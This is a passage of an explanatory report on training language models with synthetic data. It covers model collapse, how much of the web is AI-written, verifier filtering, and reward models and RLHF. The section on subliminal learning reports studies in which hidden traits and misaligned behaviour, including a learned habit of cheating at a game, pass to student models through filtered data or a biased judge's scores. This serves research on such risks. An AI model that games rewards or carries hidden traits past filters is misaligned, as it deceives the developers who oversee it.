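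They proved that, with high probability, the models stay close to the truth even as the real share of the data falls towards zero. The error shrinks as 1/√*n* and doesn't depend on the number of generations. The proof has four main conditions:

- A small change in the parameters causes only a small, smooth change in the probabilities.
- All models in the family can produce the same set of outputs.
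- Any change in the parameters has a measurable effect on what the model produces.
- The number of samples per generation is large enough. It has to grow with roughly the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of generations, which is a mild requirement.

Without such conditions, accumulation can fail quickly. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a case in which the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model is almost perfect, but the design of its model family forces it to put a tiny probability on values between 2 and 3. When it generates new data, there is a fixed chance that at least one value lands there. The family also includes models with an extremely narrow spike of probability. The second model puts this spike on the stray value because doing so makes the training data look much more probable, even though it makes the model badly wrong elsewhere. This happens even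 though all the original data is still in the training set. In another construction, collapse occurs at every sample size *n*, after a number of generations that can grow as slowly as log log *n*.

Both examples are artificial, and the paper says others probably couldn't be built without such abrupt jumps. It argues that neural networks satisfy the conditions at least approximately, but the third condition is doubtful for large networks because many of their parameters can change without noticeably affecting the output. The theorem is a good reason to expect accumulation to help, but it doesn't guarantee that accumulation will help language models.

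### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use:

1. The error on real test data rises catastrophically, though papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined.
2. The error is higher than it would be with real data alone, by any amount.
3. The error grows without limit over the generations.
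4. Variety shrinks towards zero, until the outputs are almost identical.
5. The relationship between the amount of data and performance departs from the scaling law for real data.
6. Whole categories of real data disappear or blur together.
7. Rare cases disappear.
8. The model produces things that do not occur in the real data.

The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on real photographs of faces and a growing number of synthetic ones. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because they defined collapse as any increase in that error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse,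 because their definition required the error to keep growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues find the same problem within the work of Shumailov's team. By their reading of the team's 2023 preprint, perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, rather than growing without limit. The later models mostly wrote text that was likely under the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the experiment shows collapse only in the sense that later models also produced text the first model would never have written. The experiment would also count as collapse under the definition that accepts any increase in error.

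The Gaussian proof has a similar ambiguity. The average distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer's team shows that this growth comes from the mean, which drifts a little further in a random direction in each generation, though a reader could easily attribute it to the shrinking variance.

### Which kinds of collapse are likely

The same paper argues that the catastrophic forms of collapse depend on conditions that developers don't face. Developers have kept their older collections of web pages rather than deleting them after training a model, their training sets have grown from one model to the next, and their filters have improved. The paper predicts that, with data accumulating in this way, overall error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, even if the human share of all text keeps falling. Two of its four authors also worked on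 the accumulation experiments, so it is not an independent assessment of those experiments.

The paper also argues that total collapse would take a very long time. In the copying process from the beekeeper example, according to the paper, the expected number of generations before only one kind of output is left is proportional to the number of data points times the entropy (the unpredictability) of the original data. With real text, the paper concludes, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. The formula overestimates the time when there are many kinds of output. Population genetics uses the same process to model inheritance, and a classic result in that field limits the expected time to about twice as many generations as there are data points. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, that limit is still trillions of generations. But rare cases,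 such as beekeepers, can disappear in the first generation.

Schaeffer and his co-authors accept this. They expect models to lose some rare cases and perhaps whole categories of real data, and they say that no one knows how many or how fast. Minority groups could bear much of the harm, since text by and about them is often a small part of the training data. The average loss over all test text can hide the problem almost completely. If a model's loss rises by 2 on one answer in 1,000, so that each correct token in that answer gets about a seventh of its previous probability, the average loss rises by only 0.002.

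Developers may collect more text every year but train on only a sample of it because they have limited compute. This common practice falls between replacement and accumulation. In the experiments the paper cites, the error appears to stabilise under these conditions, but no one had proved that it must.

### What the 2026 papers change

Most earlier work studied one model learning from its own output, but on the web many models learn from one another. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represented this as a network of models and derived an exact condition for collapse, meaning a much higher error than the same amount of natural data would give. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, model B trains on human text and A's output, model C trains on human text, and model D trains only on C's output. A collapses. B also collapses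 despite its human text, because A's growing errors keep entering its training data. C and D do not collapse. D needs no human text of its own because everything it learns traces back to a stable source.

A model that trains on its own output and fresh human text would also be safe under this condition. This result is fairly reassuring, since the companies behind the main language models all use human text. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of standard statistical methods, but not language models specifically.

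*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) identifies a type of damage that accumulating data may not repair. Statisticians with thousands of possible input variables often keep only those that seem most closely related to the outcome before they fit a model. Zhang and Chen show that when a model supplies the outcomes, this step can discard variables that matter, and they demonstrate it on a biological dataset with 4,088 gene measurements but only 71 observations. No later model can use a discarded variable. Accumulating data helps only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the combined data. If the generated outcomes have reversed the order, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

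Developers may also be able to detect collapse earlier. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) convert a model's outputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text, and calculate a quantity that reflects how much of the available space these points fill. This quantity falls as the outputs become more alike. The method needs only a sample of outputs, so it also works for models whose parameters are secret. Its accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how much text the model has produced in total.

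Researchers have not yet agreed on how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable with purely synthetic data and possible with even a small synthetic share. Both statements are correct for some definitions and some ways of training, but developers can't use them to estimate how much worse a model would get. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data has not been enough to stop collapse, and treats the amount required as an open question. Most of these results don't apply to developers who check generated text before training on it.

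### How much web text is machine-written

The most thorough measurement so far of AI-generated text on the web is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), by Visokay, Pan and colleagues. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of two programs that detect AI-written text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. This share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the later rate continued, the share would reach half in late 2029.

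Earlier estimates used different methods and counted different things:

| Study | What it counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
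| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English-language websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | Newly published articles, late 2024 to 2025 | About half |

The Pew figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which used one of the same two detectors but reported its results without correction. Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that the detectors miss and left out very short pages, which may explain part of the gap between 10% and 24%. They also included other languages, but that doesn't help explain the gap, because they found less AI text in those languages than in English.

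AI-generated text makes up a much larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, since many older pages date from before ChatGPT. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took 33 monthly samples of websites from the Internet Archive, ending in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Graphite, a marketing firm, found that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two had been roughly equal since, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The Axios article also cites a 2022 report by the European police agency Europol, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

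There are early signs that the web is becoming less varied. The abstract by Dolezal's team, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), links the growth of AI text to a narrower range of meanings and a more positive tone. The team found no statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy or variety in style had fallen. The theory of rare cases predicts a narrower range of meanings, but the cause may be simpler. Chatbots tend to give similar answers to many users, which would make the web more uniform even if no model trained on those answers.

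AI text is also spread unevenly across the web. Visokay's team ranked websites by centrality, meaning how many other well-connected sites link to them. Among the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% among the least central. The two least central groups, which consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. These sites probably hold much of the web's rarest information, so AI text may be growing fastest where losing human text would matter most. In the Pew samples from 2026, about 1% of .edu and .gov pages showed signs of AI authorship, compared with 9% of .com pages.

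None of these figures measures the share of machine-written text in a training corpus, which can differ because developers discard most of the pages they collect and can still use copies of the web from before 2022. Those copies would include the hive allowance if it existed then, but a developer needs the newer web for an allowance introduced this year.

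## Can checking and filtering keep generated data useful?

Checking can keep generated data useful, and can even make a student model better than the generator it learns from, as long as the verifier has information the generator lacks. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects generated items, whether it is a program, a proof checker, a person or another model. Most experiments on model collapse did not use a verifier.

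An outside check of whether an answer is correct can add information that the generator's training data lacks. If the tax developer's model answers 30% of questions correctly and can't tell which ones, each reliable check adds 0.88 bits of information on average.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can pick out the good answers it generates. They trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, a standard linear algebra calculation. Its single best guess was within 1% of the correct answer for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%.

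### Generate, check, retrain

An early version of this approach is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten examples of written-out reasoning:

1. The model reads the examples and then reasons its way to an answer for every question in the set.
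2. A program keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the kept reasoning.
4. The new model tries all the questions again, and the loop repeats until the results stop improving.

This raised GPT-J's accuracy to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. That was 12.5 points higher than when GPT-J was fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger.

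The loop stops improving the model on questions it never gets right, because they produce no reasoning to train on. Zelikman's team therefore gave the model the right answer to each failed question as a hint, asked it to justify that answer, and removed the hint before training. The program also checks only the final answer, so the reasoning behind a lucky guess can enter the training set. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so a blind guess is right a fifth of the time.

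Developers now call the method rejection sampling, and they use it to train models that write software. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) turned 100,000 substantial code changes from public projects into tasks, each with unit tests that check both the new feature and the existing ones. A strong model, Kimi K3, attempted the tasks, often for hours at a time. The team kept only the attempts that passed every test, fine-tuned a weaker model on them, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Because the weaker model learns from a stronger one's attempts, this is distillation as well as verification. A passing attempt also shows that the task can be solved, so the filter removes broken tasks.

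Checking can reject most generated attempts. In a case study in *Polar* (2026), 504 of 1,638 attempts at programming tasks passed, or 30.8%. The pass rate was over 50% for one project and under 20% for data-processing projects with long test suites, so the kept set contained a larger share of the easier work. Failed attempts can still be useful. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each step of the failed attempts, then trained only on the good steps and left the bad ones visible as context. Training without the failed attempts raised the share of problems solved by 2.4%, while including their good steps raised it by 3.7%.

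### How much of the kept data is right

Suppose the tax developer's generator is right 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. The verifier accepts 270 of the right ones and 70 of the wrong ones, so the share of right answers in the kept set is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 79\%$$

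The share falls as the verifier gets weaker:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Kept out of 1,000 | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 270 | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 340 | 79% |
| 50% | 10% | 220 | 68% |
| 90% | 30% | 480 | 56% |
| 90% | 50% | 620 | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 900 | 30% |

Accepting wrong answers does more damage here than rejecting right ones, which mostly means that the generator has to write more drafts.

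The same verifier does worse on harder questions. If the generator is right about the hive allowance only 5% of the time, only 32% of the kept answers about hives are right. The verifier accepts 14% of the drafts about hives, compared with 34% of the other drafts, so even a fairly good verifier makes a rare topic rarer. If hives came up in 1 draft in 100, they would come up in about 1 kept answer in 240.

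Real verifiers make both kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies. On one set of maths problems, a program that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those error rates, only 52% of the answers kept from the tax developer's generator would be right. Fixed rules do much worse outside mathematics. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers.

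Unit tests can let many wrong solutions through. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real projects. They ran counterexamples showing that 26.1% of the 1,854 different solutions that passed the tests were wrong. The two models that judged the solutions agreed that only about 37% were correct, and the rest remained undecided.

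In 55% of the tasks, at least one test also rejected a correct solution, for example by calling an internal function that was not in the task description. The problem affected 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved, so many tasks that look too hard are faulty. Adding one sentence to a task description raised that model's successes from none to seven out of eight.

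Models trained with reinforcement learning on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. Adding new tests that caught a quarter of the wrong solutions made no detectable difference. Accepting wrong solutions may therefore matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests, although the new tests still missed three quarters of them.

Filtering with model-written tests can also narrow the training data. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that applying such tests strictly favours simpler problems and discards valuable solutions. The model-written tests gave the same verdicts as expert-written tests barely more often than chance.

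### How many errors a student can tolerate

A student can learn well from data that is only 79% right if the errors average out. Feng and colleagues analysed a student that sorts items into two classes, using labels from a generator that is wrong a share *p* of the time. The verifier accepts a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the student becomes perfect if *p* is below the breakdown point

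$$p_{*} = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\varphi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if *p* is above it. At the breakdown point, the kept set contains equal numbers of right and wrong labels. Without a verifier *p*\* is 0.5, and with the 90%-and-10% verifier it is 0.9. A generator that is wrong 70% of the time is useless in this theory without a verifier, but any verifier that accepts 90% of right labels and fewer than 39% of wrong ones makes it good enough.

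The experiments were less clear-cut. The researchers trained new models on up to 10 million of the eigenvalue model's answers, 50 times as many examples as it had learned from. New models trained on unchecked answers did worse than the eigenvalue model. When the researchers kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

They then let some bad answers through at random. The student still beat the generator once *p*\* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting just over half of the bad answers. At that level, only about a third of the kept answers would have been right. The two-class formula would have required a *p*\* of about 0.8. Eigenvalues can be wrong in many different ways, which may be why the bad answers did less harm than the theory predicts.

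In the other experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it write its own summaries. They kept the eighth of its summaries that were closest to the human ones, and a student model trained on these beat one trained on the whole human collection. But this verifier needed a human summary of every article, so it saved no human work.

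Llama 3 was a more realistic verifier. It wrote better summaries than Llama 2, yet a student trained on its selection did no better than one trained on a random selection. A student trained on Llama 2's selection from its own output did better, and outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues explain that a verifier's value depends on both its own ability and how its judgements relate to the generator's mistakes. They also think that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn, and that the additional articles added new information.

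### When stricter checking makes things worse

A stricter standard can do harm even when the verifier never makes a mistake. Ana's home-office claim should come to 1,260 crowns. Suppose the generator always gives 1,300. A verifier that allows an error of 50 crowns accepts every draft, and the student learns to produce 1,300. A verifier that allows an error of 10 rejects every draft, so the student has nothing to learn from. But if the drafts vary widely around 1,300, those within 10 crowns of the correct amount average close to 1,260, and the student can learn the right figure.

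In October 2026, Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, worked this out for linear regression. When retraining updates every parameter, the error is roughly, leaving out constant factors,

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{d}{n}\min\left(1, \frac{\delta^4}{\tilde{\sigma}^4}\right) + \frac{d}{k}\min\left(\delta^2, \tilde{\sigma}^2\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of inputs, *n* is the number of real examples behind the generator, and *k* is the number of generated examples that the verifier accepts. The verifier allows an error of up to δ, and σ̃ is the amount of random scatter added to the generator's answers. The first term is the error the student gets from the generator. If δ is half of σ̃, that term shrinks to about a sixteenth of its size, but it doesn't shrink at all without enough scatter. The second term is the random error in the accepted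 examples, which grows if too few pass.

The result changes when developers retrain only some of the parameters, as they often do to save compute. Errors in the frozen parameters make the accepted examples noisier. Making the standard stricter by lowering δ doesn't reduce that noise, and it leaves fewer examples to average it out. As δ decreases, the student's error therefore falls at first and then rises.

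### What happens over many rounds

Sheen and Zhou's verifier knows the truth, so a strict enough standard makes the original error shrink by a constant factor in every round of full retraining. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied one that can be mistaken. They proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

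where θ*ₖ* stands for the model's parameters after *k* rounds, θ*_c* for the parameters the verifier believes to be right, and ρ is a number below 1. If ρ were 0.8, ten rounds would remove about 99% of the squared distance between the model and the verifier's beliefs.

If the verifier has the yearly limit for home-office claims as 215 days instead of 210, the model will eventually learn 215 too. A stricter verifier only makes this happen sooner. The early rounds of training can still improve the model, because filtering reduces its random errors before the verifier's bias becomes the main source of error.

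Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images and then, for 40 rounds, on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of difference from real images, where lower is better, it scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had learned from those 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

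Repeatedly selecting outputs by human preference can also narrow the range of what a model produces. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a company chooses what its model learns from and the public chooses which outputs to share. It proves that no selection rule of the kind it studies can simultaneously preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting model.

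*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection can undo the protection that comes from keeping old data. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to some real values, generates new ones, and adds only the half closest to the average to the old data. The middle half of a bell curve has 14% of the whole curve's variance. If each round adds as many values as there were real ones, the variance of the combined data falls to 57% of the original after one round, 14% after ten and 2% after a hundred. Without selection, the variance would settle at about 98% on average if each round added 100 values.

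In their more general version, the variance falls towards zero as a power of the number of rounds. A hospital that checks generated patient records against its own patients could lose variety in this way, because the records it rejects as unrealistic may describe people treated elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by combining information from several institutions into a shared reference, without pooling the raw records.

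### Detecting machine-written text

Developers can also use a detector as the verifier to filter out machine-written text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector and used its scores to sample probable human text more often. This prevented collapse in two small language models and improved their performance when there was enough human text.

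Small error rates affect many pages at the scale of the web. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. Suppose also that 24% of pages are machine-written, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026. Out of a billion pages, the detector would flag 228 million machine-written pages and 15 million human-written ones. Only 1.6% of the remaining pages would be machine-written. But on .edu and .gov sites, where about 1% of pages show signs of AI authorship, two thirds of the flagged pages would be human-written.

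The errors may also concentrate in particular fields, because legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections instead of single pages, based on their vocabulary, their rare phrases and how closely several small models' estimates of the text's predictability match. A simple method of setting the threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as intended, but a more careful method came close to the target. In the paper's small test, the machine-written text had not measurably harmed accuracy, so it is unclear whether removing it would help.

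### Traits that pass through filters

A model can learn a trait from generated data even after a filter has removed every mention of that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more often than a copy trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. They reported the same effect for misaligned behaviour, and when the training data was computer code or written reasoning.

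van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, and each student trained on 10,000 of those that passed the filter. When the teacher's trait was a fondness for Donald Trump, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish a trait-bearing teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a better filter of that kind would not have helped. But the effect varied widely. Some animals became less popular with the student, and a student based on the French model Ministral showed almost no change.

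*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model's traits can also pass to a student model through ordinary prose, in the form of faithful paraphrases, which developers now produce in bulk for pretraining. The effect was strong for only two of the five animal preferences tested, and the teacher and student were the same small model.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to skills and hidden behaviour. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 59.8% after it was trained on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at the task. In another test, students trained only on numbers picked up a teacher's habit of cheating at a game and tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes.

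The trait can outlast several generations of filtering. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of models, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on numbers its predecessor generated. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did. The tenth generation stopped mentioning owls when the default instructions used in training were removed, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the preference. These figures come from three chains of models, two of which the team chose because an unusually large share of their data passed the filter.

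Subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that saves computation by leaving the model's parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions given to the student. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. These limits may not apply to OpenAI's models, where Cloud's team found its most reliable effects, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

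The teacher and student usually need to share a starting model for a trait to pass between them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that the effect did not appear in the original experiments when their starting models differed. One hypothesis is that a model's parameters link certain numbers to certain animals, so learning to favour the numbers also makes the animal more likely, and that these links differ between models. Using different starting models is not a complete safeguard. Vo and colleagues cite a later study in which natural-language text passed a trait between models with different architectures.

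A verifier can transmit traits too, even if it writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference scored a student's outputs, and the student could acquire the preference through the scores alone. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and those of an ordinary judge. They detected no transfer when the judge and the student were built on different models.

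## How does a reward model turn a few human judgements into much training signal?

No program can check whether an explanation of the home-office rules is clear, or whether it answers the question the taxpayer meant to ask. For such cases, developers use a reward model, often trained on only tens of thousands of human comparisons. That is enough because the reward model starts out as a language model that already represents the content and style of an answer. The comparisons only have to show which of those qualities people prefer.

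### From comparisons to scores

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model, removes the last layer, which predicts the next token, and adds one that produces a single number. This number is *r*(*x*, *y*), the score of answer *y* to question *x*. The Bradley-Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects scores to people's choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

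Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 raises the chance to 88%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

Training makes the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. If *y_w* is the answer an expert chose and *y_l* the one the expert passed over, the loss for that pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

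The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Suppose 73 of 100 experts prefer the first of two answers. The average loss is lowest when that answer scores 1 point higher, because a wider gap would add more loss from the 27 experts who disagree than it would remove from the other 73. The size of the gap therefore reflects how divided the experts are.

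A reward model's scores have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted their model's scores so that answers written by people averaged zero. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

If a developer trained only the new last layer, the score would be a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses to represent an answer. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters uses 4,096 such numbers, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fitting the weights would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two answers' numbers. The tax developer's 5,000 comparisons could not determine 7 billion parameters from scratch, but they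 contain a good deal of information about 4,096 weights. Developers usually train the whole network, but it starts from the same representation.

People can also rank several answers at once. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine answers per question, giving 6 to 36 pairs. Some of these comparisons follow from others, since anyone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. A full ranking of nine answers therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 separate verdicts could. When Ouyang's team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one question together prevented the overfitting.

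The resulting reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would.

### From scores to a trained policy

In the next stage, reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards. The policy π should maximise

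$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where π_ref is the starting model. The second term averages to β times the KL divergence of the policy from that model. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable.

For each question, the policy that maximises this quantity gives every answer a probability proportional to

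$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model opens its home-office answers with "Yes" half of the time and "It depends" the other half, the optimal policy opens with "Yes" 90% of the time when "Yes" scores β ln 9 higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a β of 0.05 in its experiments, which makes the gap 0.11. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, experts with that score gap prefer "Yes" only 53% of the time. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among experts into a large difference in the model's behaviour, which is one reason errors in the scores matter so much when optimisation is strong.

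Rearranging the formula gives the score as β ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for both answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. This is simpler, but the policy learns only from pairs that someone has already compared. In online DPO, a judge model compares the policy's new drafts during training.

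### How many answers each judgement covers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early use of the method on language models, in which OpenAI researchers trained them to summarise Reddit posts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives comparable details for a recent pipeline that writes short stories.

| | Human input | Answers people compared | Answers scored in one training run |
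|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | up to 130,000 | 1 million |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,000 rankings | 132,000 to 297,000 | 256,000 |
| Stories, 2026 | 21,000 pairs, ordered by Reddit votes | up to 42,000 | about 177,000 |

Within a single run, the reward model scores fewer new outputs per human-judged output than one might expect. It scored about eight new summaries for every one that people had compared. The ratio was about four to one for stories, and only one or two to one for InstructGPT answers.

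Reusing a reward model adds much more training signal. Raychev's team first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the Reddit votes, had it relabel about 21,800 further pairs, and trained smaller judges on those labels. The judges then compared two stories for each of 192 prompts at each of roughly 460 training steps. The main comparison needed 16 such runs, so votes on 21,000 pairs led to judgements of about 2.8 million stories. No one was hired to provide those votes, which Reddit users had cast for their own reasons.

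A developer can also reuse someone else's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, included a stage that used the questions from HH-RLHF, an older dataset, but not the human preferences recorded in it. An open reward model from Skywork AI provided all the rewards in that stage, so the stage required no new human judgements.

More comparisons improve a reward model steadily but only slightly. In the summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At about 1.1 points per doubling, the hundredfold increase in comparisons that the tax developer would like would add about seven points.

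### Why judging can need less human work than writing

Recognising a good answer is usually easier and faster than writing one. An expert who needs an hour to explain the rules for home offices may need five minutes to pick the better of two explanations. Liu, Shi and Sun add that qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness rarely have a single correct form that an example could show.

Comparisons also let the policy become better than the people who write examples. A model that imitates human answers learns their faults too, while one trained on comparisons can combine the best features of many drafts, including some that none of the experts would have thought of. In the summarisation experiments, people preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. Because people judge the model's own drafts, comparisons also correct mistakes it actually makes,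 which an expert's example doesn't show. Ouyang's team used about 13,000 questions with example answers as well as the 33,000 rankings. Labellers preferred the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The advantage disappears if the judges can't tell which answer is better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much this matters by having the same annotators check preference pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to each question should contain, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and strong chatbots and run code. For the tax developer, an expert who picks the more convincing answer without looking up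 the rule may add very little. Looking it up takes time, which makes each judgement more expensive.

Labellers may also want something different from what the developer wants. In an earlier OpenAI summarisation project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered poor. The 2020 team therefore trained its labellers closely and checked how often they agreed with the researchers.

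Training on very few comparisons can make a model worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Before training, a judge model preferred its summaries to the reference ones 41% of the time. This fell to 20% after 230 comparisons, and it took about 6,000, at an estimated cost of $7,800, to get back to 42%. With 12,000 comparisons it reached 53%. The researchers suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Two other models, which could hardly summarise before training, showed no such dip.

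### Larger and cleaner preference sets

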